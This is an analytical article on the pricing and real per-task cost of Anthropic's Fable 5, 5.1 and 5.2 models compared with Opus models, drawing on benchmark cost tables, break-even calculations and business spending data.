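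The price of Mythos 5 is some evidence for the cost explanation. Organisations that defend computer networks would probably pay extra for a version with the cybersecurity checks off, especially since they had recently faced a much higher list price. Anthropic charged them the same as everyone else for a version that takes the same amount of computation to run. It may also have kept the price down because it wanted them to use the model for defence.

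Competitors' prices support the other explanation. Fable 5 cost more than OpenAI's standard GPT-5.5 but, as Davies pointed out, less than the pro version of that model. Anthropic could therefore double the Opus price and still charge less than a rival did for its best model.

The uniform doubling also suggests a commercial decision. Fable 5's prices for input, output, cache writes and cache reads are all exactly twice those of Opus 4.8. These use the chips in different ways, so it would be a coincidence if Anthropic's costs for all four had doubled. Anthropic more likely picked a simple multiple that covered the higher cost of running the model and that it thought customers would accept.

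Cost and willingness to pay are also hard to separate while chips are scarce. The real cost of running Fable 5 on a machine for an hour includes the revenue Anthropic could have earned by running Opus 4.8 on it instead, which depends on what Opus customers will pay.

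## What did Fable 5 cost in real use, and was it worth double?

On launch day, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that Fable 5 gave customers a "lower overall cost per task", even though each token cost twice as much as on Opus 4.8. Tests by outside companies mostly contradict this. At the same effort setting, Fable 5 usually cost between 1.5 and 3 times as much per task as Opus 4.8. The claim is better supported for difficult programming, where Fable 5 on a low or medium setting could match Opus 4.8 on its highest setting for less money.

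### The break-even point

A model with a higher token price can still cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens or fails less often. If a customer retries a task until it succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected cost of finishing the task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs twice as much as a single attempt.

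SWE-Bench Pro gives models real software problems and runs tests to check their fixes. At launch, Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. If an Opus attempt costs $3.00, each solved task costs an average of $4.34, including failed attempts. A Fable attempt with the same number of tokens costs $6.00, or $7.47 per solved task, which is 72% more. To break even at double the token price, Fable can spend at most $3.48 per attempt, which means using no more than about 58% of the tokens Opus uses.

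The threshold varies a lot between tests. The table adds scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks at a computer's command line. FrontierCode is a programming test from the AI company Cognition. Its Main set has 100 difficult tasks, and Diamond is the 50 hardest of them.

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 breaks even at |
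|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 51% of Opus's tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3% | 69.2% | 58% |
| FrontierCode Main, pass rate | 48.8% | 37.3% | 65% |
| FrontierCode Diamond, pass rate | 30.2% | 14.5% | 104% |

On Terminal-Bench, both models succeed so often that Fable 5 would have to use about half as many tokens per attempt as Opus 4.8 to match its cost per finished task. On Diamond, Opus 4.8 fails so often that Fable 5 could use slightly more tokens per attempt and still cost less per finished task.

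Real work rarely fits these assumptions. A score of 69.2% might mean that Opus always solves about seven tasks in ten and never solves the rest, in which case retrying only wastes money. The calculation also ignores staff time. If checking each attempt takes $20 of staff time, a finished task in the SWE-Bench Pro example costs $33.24 with Opus and $32.38 with Fable 5, even if Fable 5 saves no tokens. The two models cost the same when a check costs about $15.70, or about 16 minutes at $60 an hour.

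### Results on a broad index

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines the results of ten evaluations, from exam questions to long office and programming jobs, into an Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at launch, the highest of any model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, running all the evaluations cost $9,940, compared with $4,970 for Opus 4.8, which scored about 5.7% lower. The cost exactly doubled, as did the token price, so Fable 5 apparently used no fewer tokens overall.

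A week later, the firm revised the index, began counting the effect of caching on cost, and introduced a cost per task, which is the total cost of the run divided by the number of tasks. In the new version, Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8 scored 56 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm measured both models' costs again in July for its *Opus 5* (2026).

| Measurement | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
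| 9 June, whole index | $9,940 | $4,970 | 2.0 |
| 16 June, per task | $3.25 | $1.78 | 1.8 |
| 24 July, per task | $2.75 | $1.80 | 1.5 |

Fable 5's cost per task fell by 15% between the June and July measurements while its score stayed at 60. By September the cost was back up to $3.14, according to Artificial Analysis, so small differences in these figures probably mean little. If we treat the index score as a success rate, which it is not, Fable 5 cost 1.7 times as much per success as Opus 4.8 in June and 1.4 times as much in July.

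The premium was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions that is one of the hardest parts of the index. Fable 5's run cost about $2,174, the most the firm had recorded, but only 10% more than the most expensive earlier run by an Opus model. Fable 5 scored over seven points higher than Opus 4.8.

The overall score may also understate Fable 5's advantage on long jobs. GDPval-AA, one of the index's evaluations, rates models' office work on an Elo scale, as used in chess. At launch Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 42 points, which on the usual scale means judges would prefer its work about 56% of the time. The revised version gave models up to 250 turns per task instead of 100, and the lead grew to 180 points, or about 74%. This fits Anthropic's statement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model's lead grows with the length and complexity of the task. But Artificial Analysis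 changed the judges at the same time, so the higher turn limit may not explain all of the increase.

### The same models at five effort settings

Artificial Analysis ran both models at maximum effort, which few customers would use for everything. Cursor, which makes the code editor, publishes results at all five effort settings. Its benchmark, CursorBench, consists of ambiguous programming tasks from real Cursor sessions. Cursor calculates costs by applying list prices, including cache prices, to the tokens each model used.

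The table shows the results for version 3.2 of the test. The last column is the cost per task divided by the score, which treats the score as a success rate.

| Effort | Fable 5 score | Fable 5 cost per task | Opus 4.8 score | Opus 4.8 cost per task | Cost per success, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.1% | $4.46 | 53.1% | $2.02 | $7.18 and $3.80 |
| Medium | 65.2% | $6.80 | 56.1% | $2.81 | $10.43 and $5.01 |
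| High (default) | 66.5% | $8.77 | 58.0% | $3.15 | $13.19 and $5.43 |
| Extra high | 68.4% | $11.73 | 59.4% | $4.50 | $17.15 and $7.58 |
| Max | 70.5% | $17.32 | 62.3% | $5.77 | $24.57 and $9.26 |

At the same effort setting, Fable 5 cost 1.9 to 2.7 times as much per success. In the launch version of the test, Cursor (2026), the ratio was lower, at 1.6 to 2.1. Neither result supports Penn's claim for a customer who switched models without changing the effort setting.

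But the effort settings aren't equivalent across the two models. Fable 5 at low effort scored about the same as Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, while using a quarter of the tokens and costing 23% less. It also beat Opus 4.8 at extra high effort for almost the same cost. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is "more token-efficient" is therefore right when comparing results of the same quality, at least near the top of Opus's range. At the default setting, however, Fable 5 used 30% more tokens than Opus.

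Those token counts appear to cover only output. At $50 per million, Fable 5's 43,747 tokens per task at the default setting would cost $2.19, a quarter of the actual $8.77. Most of the rest must come from reading and caching text. Fable 5 took 48 steps per task, compared with Opus's 33, so it reread text more often.

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) found a clearer saving on a different programming test. Fable 5 wrote 36% less reasoning text than Opus 4.8 and made 10% fewer tool calls, partly because it read only the lines it needed instead of whole files. Even so, it wrote 64% as much reasoning text as Opus 4.8, which is above the 58% threshold for SWE-Bench Pro, and reasoning is only part of the total cost.

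For tasks that Opus never finishes, the cost of each extra success is more useful than the average cost. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 at the default setting adds $5.62 per task and 8.5 successes per 100 tasks, so each extra success costs about $66. That is worth paying if a programmer would otherwise spend two hours on the task, but not if the fix takes ten minutes.

A customer could pay less by trying Opus first and giving Fable 5 only the tasks Opus fails. For 100 tasks, this would cost about $683, compared with $877 for Fable 5 alone, and should solve at least as many. It works only if the customer can cheaply tell which attempts failed.

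### Code that a maintainer would accept

The best evidence for Penn's claim comes from FrontierCode, which sets a stricter standard than most programming tests. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution passes only if it meets every condition the maintainer considers essential for accepting the code. These conditions can cover the code's quality as well as whether it works. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting.

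One task is to write a single new function that handles every warning message in a program. Opus 4.8 consistently used the function only for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaved identically, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would miss those lines. Opus's version would have satisfied a customer who needed a quick script, but might not satisfy a team maintaining the program for years.

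Anthropic pointed out at launch that Fable 5 led this test even at medium effort. Critical Insights' *What FrontierCode actually tells* compared the costs in Anthropic's chart for Diamond. Fable 5's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to about 31% at maximum. At medium effort it scored higher and cost less than Opus 4.8 at extra high effort. At high effort it scored much higher than Opus at maximum effort and cost slightly less. Opus scored slightly lower at maximum effort than one setting below.

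These comparisons are approximate because a reader estimated them from a chart with a compressed cost scale. Diamond also has only 50 tasks, and Fable 5 failed about 70% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that Cognition later revised the benchmark to give zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online. Still, the gap in pass rates is large, so customers pay for fewer failed attempts with Fable 5 and can use a lower effort setting.

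Opus 4.8 is also a fairly expensive model to compare against. Lu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens and offered a better balance of cost and ability, although it solved far fewer of the hardest tasks.

### Bills from individual users

The bills that users have published are anecdotes that show what heavy use could cost, but they are little evidence of what a typical customer spends. At list price, Willison's usage on launch day came to $110 and the sheets.works team's came to $210, but their plans covered both amounts.

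The largest figure comes from Puter, which got the Firefox browser to run inside another browser. Willison (2026), in *Firefox in WebAssembly*, reported that the project used an estimated $25,000 worth of Opus and Fable tokens. The estimate doesn't separate the two models. Puter paid much less because it used a Max subscription.

The blog post *Claude Fable 5: When the $10/$50 Flagship Is Worth It* (2026) describes one demanding task that used about a quarter of a usage window on the most expensive Max plan. The post estimates that three such tasks a day would cost about $3,000 a month in credits, or roughly $33 each. It was published on 10 July, before Anthropic decided to keep the model in Max plans.

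At $33, a task would cost about twice the CursorBench average at maximum effort, which is plausible for a big job. The author's estimate of 50 cents to $2 for the same task with Claude Sonnet 5 is harder to believe. That is less than a sixteenth of the Fable 5 cost, while on CursorBench Sonnet 5 cost about a third as much as Fable 5 at matching settings.

Many subscribers could not have worked out such figures. futurestackreviews tested the model on a Max plan in July and found that Claude Code showed usage in tokens, the Claude app showed it as a percentage, and dollar amounts appeared only after the user started spending credits.

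### How much businesses spent on Fable 5

Businesses bought less of Fable 5 than one might expect from its test scores. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* used data from a product that tracks companies' spending on tokens. In its first month back, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens these companies bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models. In July, Fable 5 brought in about three quarters as much money as Sol.

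The government suspension hardly affects the July figures, because Fable 5 was available from 1 July. It matters more for Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026), which reported an 11% share "two months after its release" and said that growth had stalled. Because of the suspension, customers had had only about six weeks to adopt the model.

The two Ramp percentages imply that companies paid about twice as much for an average Fable token as for an average token from Anthropic's other models. Fable 5's list price is also about twice that of Opus 4.8.

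Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, wrote that the companies in this dataset are somewhat more technical than those in Ramp's usual sample, so Fable 5's true share was probably lower. The token purchase data also exclude any use covered by a subscription.

In a second Ramp breakdown, quoted by Willison, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of July spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%. Fable came third, so its share was at most 8.3%. The leading shares are so low that this breakdown probably includes spending Ramp could not assign to a model, which would explain why Fable's share is below 11.4% here.

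Kharazian concluded that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay, and that for them "more performance is not worth the price tag". Willison also thought the data supported the idea that cost had made Fable less popular. Price probably explains much of this, but companies had other reasons to hesitate. Some could not accept the 30-day retention rule, and all of them had just seen the model become unavailable overnight.

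We would also expect a small share if customers used Fable 5 sensibly. Anthropic promoted it for unusually hard work, and one of its customer stories is about Cursor using it for the "hardest 1% of problems". A company that used Fable 5 only for such work and Opus for everything else would spend only a small part of its budget on Fable 5. We can't tell from the data whether customers who bought little of it thought it was overpriced or saved it for the right tasks.

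### Which work justified the price

Fable 5 was most clearly worth double the price for long, difficult programming jobs where mistakes cost more than tokens. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Silas Alberti said that earlier agents could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". An earlier Opus model had finished a database migration but introduced several subtle bugs. This customer story is on Anthropic's own website and favors the model, but it agrees with the FrontierCode results. Subtle bugs also make it risky to try the cheaper model first, because the customer may not notice that it failed.

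Some web research probably justified the price too. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information online, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was significantly more accurate than Opus 4.8 at the same cost per task. The two models were much closer on DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists of answers. Mythos 5 got 87.0% of the lists fully right and Opus 4.8 got 84.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Such a small gain is worth double the price only if errors are very expensive.

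Fable 5 was poor value for work close to the blocked subjects. Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity checks, scored 88% on Terminal-Bench, 5.3 points more than Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers interrupted 20.9% of its attempts and passed them to Opus, which reduced the lead to 1.6 points. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's standing in independent tests dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Refusals would also have been failures for API customers who had not set up fallback.

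For routine programming, Opus 4.8 was a better buy than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 solved 58% of the CursorBench tasks at its default setting for $3.15 each, and GPT-5.5 solved about as many for $2.05 each.

On 24 July, when Fable 5 had been available for about four weeks in total, Anthropic released Opus 5 at Opus 4.8's token prices. This made the case for paying double much weaker. On CursorBench, Opus 5 matched Fable 5 at high effort for $3.91 per task instead of $8.77. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) rated Opus 5's work higher and measured its cost at $17.79 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5. Fable 5 still had more factual knowledge, which gave some customers a reason to keep using it.

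## How and why did the price fall after June?

Anthropic still lists Fable 5 at the June rates of $10 and $50, with cache reads at $1. Similar work became cheaper because the company released newer models at lower rates, so customers who pay by the token save money only if they switch to one.

The table gives the rates in dollars per million tokens. The last column applies them to the 50-turn agent from the June price list, which reads 100,000 cached tokens and writes 1,000 in each turn.

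| Model | On sale from | Input | Output | Cache write, 5 minutes | Cache read | 50-turn agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $8.75 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 | $25 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $4.38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $5.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | Autumn | $4 | $20 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 | $40 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $4.00 |

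### July: Opus 5 at half the price

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* said the new model came close to Fable 5's intelligence "at half the price". This refers to Opus 5's token price, which was the same as Opus 4.8's.

The cost per task also roughly halved on some tests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that, with both models at maximum effort on CursorBench, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. At those rates, Fable 5 would solve one more task in every 200 and cost about $1,800 more. The half-point gap could also be due to chance. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost.

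*Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic still recommended Fable 5 for projects that a model might handle alone for days. Opus 5 also clearly trailed Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked much of that work, so few Fable 5 customers could have used the advantage.

Opus 5 also became the strongest model included in Claude Pro. Pro subscribers had lost included access to Fable 5 on 20 July. Four days later, they got a model nearly as good without paying for credits.

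### September: cheaper cache reads

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the base and cache-write rates but cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25. The cut also applied on the three clouds. Anthropic's August rate card adds 10% on Amazon and Google for requests kept within a region or geographic area, which brings the price of a cache read to $0.275.

Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work and up to 45% less for heavily agentic work, according to The Free Press Journal. If the saving comes entirely from cache reads, then cache reads made up about a third of a typical Fable 5 bill and up to 60% of a heavily agentic one.

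Some customers could have saved more than 45%. The launch-day tokens in Willison's published breakdown cost $82.91 at June rates and would have cost $39.71 at Fable 5.1's rates, or 52% less. The sheets.works team's cost would have fallen by 44%, from $210.15 to $116.90. The invented 100-round agent, whose text grows as it works, would have cost $7.77 instead of $15.79, or 51% less.

Customers who didn't use caching saved nothing, and neither did those whose agents paused so long between steps that the cache expired every time.

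Before the cut, Fable cost twice as much as Opus for every kind of token. Fable 5.1 still cost twice as much as Opus 5 for everything except cache reads, which cost half as much. As a result, the 50-turn agent cost only 14% more on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5.

### November: 20% off every rate

Fable 5.2 was the first Fable model with a lower base price. Every rate on Anthropic's price list, including both cache-write rates, is 20% lower than for Fable 5.1. The 50-turn agent costs $4.00 on Fable 5.2 ($1.00 for the cache write, $1.00 for reads and $2.00 for output), which is 54% less than in June.

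This time, customers who don't use caching also saved money. The cost of running the agent without caching fell from $52.50 to $42.00, and the cost of a single request with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens fell from $2.00 to $1.60.

Opus had already become cheaper by then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, that model does most jobs as well as Fable 5.1, and running it is 40% cheaper than running Opus 5. The saving for the 50-turn agent is similar, at 43%. Fable 5.2 therefore still costs twice as much as the current Opus model for input and output (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*), although cache reads cost the same on both.

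### Why a bill can rise when token prices fall

These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens, but Fable 5.1 often writes more. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Artificial Analysis ran both models at maximum effort, the cost per task was nearly a fifth higher for Fable 5.1, at $3.69 compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 wrote 140 million output tokens across the index, compared with 83 million for Fable 5. Anthropic had not cut the price of output tokens, so the extra output cost more than the cheaper cache reads saved.

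Cognition, by contrast, measured a fall from $5.84 to $2.68 per task, or 54%. The cache discount could explain all of that only if cache reads made up 72% of the earlier cost. That is possible for a programming agent, since cache reads made up 69% of Willison's cost. If the share was lower, Fable 5.1 must also have used fewer tokens.

Both results can be right because they measure different work. The Artificial Analysis index includes exam questions, where a model generates long reasoning but has little stored text to reread, unlike a programming agent. For the 50-turn agent, the September discount saves $3.75, enough to pay for another 75,000 output tokens. Fable 5.1 could write two and a half times as much as Fable 5 before the bill returned to $8.75, ignoring the cost of rereading the extra text.

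The cost per task also depends on the effort setting. In the Artificial Analysis results that paddo cites, Fable 5.1 at high effort matched Fable 5's maximum-effort score for less than half of what Fable 5.1 costs at maximum effort. That is less than about $1.85 per task, at least 41% cheaper than Fable 5 at maximum effort.

Part of the extra writing at the top settings is duplication. Anthropic's prompting guide, which paddo quotes, warns that Fable 5.1 may draft much of a long document in its thinking and then repeat it in the answer. A 10,000-token report drafted in full this way would use 20,000 output tokens and cost $1.00 instead of $0.50. The guide also says the model is more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite a whole text file when a small edit would do.

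Fable 5.2's costs vary even more. On FrontierCode 2.0, a later version of Cognition's programming test, the model cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort, according to Franzen, who took the figures from Anthropic's technical report. The model also scored lower at maximum effort than at the next setting down.

Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.2's high-effort score only at maximum effort, which cost $12.82 per task. Most of its rates are half of Fable 5.2's, so it must have used roughly two to four times as many tokens, depending on how many came from the cache. This comparison favours Fable 5.2 because it uses a middle setting for that model and the most expensive one for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 also gains little from its top setting, a customer could get nearly the same result for much less at a lower setting.

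### Why subscribers did not benefit

Cheaper cache reads did not benefit subscribers who stayed within their plan's limits. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it said the savings applied "wherever usage is billed by token, such as on our API", which excludes use within those limits. Anthropic has not published how much each kind of token counts towards the limits, and it kept Fable models capped at half of the weekly limit.

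To see where the money went, paddo priced ten days of Claude Code transcripts at API rates.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 8,002 | 1,245 |
| Cost per turn at API rates | $0.42 | $0.26 |
| Output tokens per turn | 990 | 1,207 |

Cache reads made up 67% of the Fable 5 cost and output 12%. At Fable 5's cache-read price, the Fable 5.1 turns would have cost $0.45 each, so the lower cache-read price cut their cost by 43%. An API customer doing the same work would have paid much less per turn despite the extra output. A Max plan subscriber gets the extra output with no announced discount to offset it.

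These figures cover one person's work over a few days, and the two models' tasks were not identical. Cost per turn also doesn't show how many turns it takes to finish a job. But the high share of cache reads is consistent with the launch-day bills, and the increase in output matches the direction of the Artificial Analysis result.

It is less certain how much faster Fable 5.1 uses up a plan's allowance. If limits counted only output, 22% more output per turn would make an allowance last for 18% fewer turns. A Reddit user who tested two accounts on the most expensive Max plan estimated that subscribers might get only a third or a quarter of their previous time with the model. That user was running several agents at once at high effort, and eight of them used up a five-hour allowance in 8 minutes.

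Other Reddit users reported reaching the five-hour limit in 15 to 20 minutes. This is weak evidence of a change, because one subscriber had reached it in under 8 minutes with Fable 5 in June. The complaints about weekly limits may have had another cause, since Anthropic's 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits was due to end on 31 August, the day before Fable 5.1 came out.

Subscribers who pay with usage credits did benefit from the lower prices, because credits are charged at API rates. On Pro, $100 of credit covers 11 runs of the 50-turn agent on Fable 5, 20 on Fable 5.1 and 25 on Fable 5.2.

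### What drove the cuts?

Competition is the best-supported explanation. Customers had been complaining about Fable 5's bills since the summer. Forlini reported in July that businesses and developers were using up their token budgets, and that OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.6 as token-efficient. Axios concluded that Anthropic made the many changes in Fable 5.1, including the cheaper cache reads, to keep customers.

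OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of Fable 5.1, at $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached tokens, the same rates Anthropic had set for Fable 5 in June. In November, Anthropic undercut those rates by 20% for input and output and by 80% for cached tokens, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). If both models used the same number of tokens, the 50-turn agent's cache reads and output would cost $7.50 on Astra and $3.00 on Fable 5.2.

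Anthropic had commercial reasons to cut prices. Its growth had slowed in the third quarter, just before its public share sale. Forlini also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had gained ground in recent months because it was cheaper. Anthropic could afford to lower prices because its margin on serving customers was high, at about 85% in the first half of the year.

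Anthropic's own Opus models probably added to the pressure to cut the price. Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1's quality for most purposes at $4 and $20, while the old Fable price was two and a half times as high. The November cut brought the ratio back to two.

Cheaper serving probably helped, but the evidence is better for November than for September. Anthropic cut only one rate in September, and it could have cut them all if Fable had become cheaper to run in general. It may have found a cheaper way to store and reread text, but the discounts on cache reads look more like a pricing decision than a technical saving passed on to everyone. A cache read costs 2.5% of the input price on Fable 5.1 and 5.2, 5% on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 10% on every other model, including the recent Haiku 5.5. The largest discount is on the most expensive models, which Anthropic sells for long agent runs.

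Anthropic advertised output up to 30% faster for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. If each machine still serves as many users at that speed, the cost of an output token falls by 23%, close to the 20% price cut. The similarity would be a coincidence if Anthropic achieved the speed by serving fewer users at once, which makes each token more expensive. The 30% is also a maximum, so the average saving may have been smaller.

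Extra capacity is the weakest explanation for the cuts. Anthropic cited new capacity when it extended subscriber access in July, but it was still renting short-term compute at a premium in the third quarter, and a company short of chips has a reason to keep prices high. More capacity let Anthropic serve any extra demand from lower prices, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted that demand. Cutting the price of cache reads was relatively safe during a shortage, because the model does not have to process the stored text again.

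### Plans and availability in December 2026

In early December, Anthropic's help page listed the same terms for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. These were essentially the 20 July terms, with the new Ultra plan added.

| Customer | Access to the three Fable models |
|---|---|
| Max, Ultra | Included, up to half the weekly limit |
| Premium seats, Team and seat-based Enterprise | Included, up to half the weekly limit |
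| Pro, Team Standard seats | Usage credits |
| Standard seats, seat-based Enterprise | Usage credits, if the organisation has enabled them |
| API, consumption-based Enterprise | Paid by the token |
| Free plan | No access |

Anthropic did not repeat July's one-time $100 credit for either newer model, but it did offer subscribers temporary extras with Fable 5.2. Vonk reported that people whose plans include Fable got one to three resets of their Fable limit, depending on how long they had subscribed. Pro and Team Standard users could use up to half their weekly limit on the model during the offer.

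Paying customers can still select Fable 5 in the Claude apps and Claude Code, and API customers can still use it at the June price. Anthropic has promised not to retire it before 9 June 2027.

Few API customers have a financial reason to stay with Fable 5, because Fable 5.2 costs less for every kind of token. A company might still keep Fable 5 in software it has already tested, or because the model uses fewer tokens for a particular job. Developers have to switch models themselves. On Enterprise plans, Anthropic planned to add Fable 5.2 seven days after launch for users who already had a Fable model. It also planned to make Fable 5.2 the default for users whose default was an older Fable model. Administrators could opt out of these changes.
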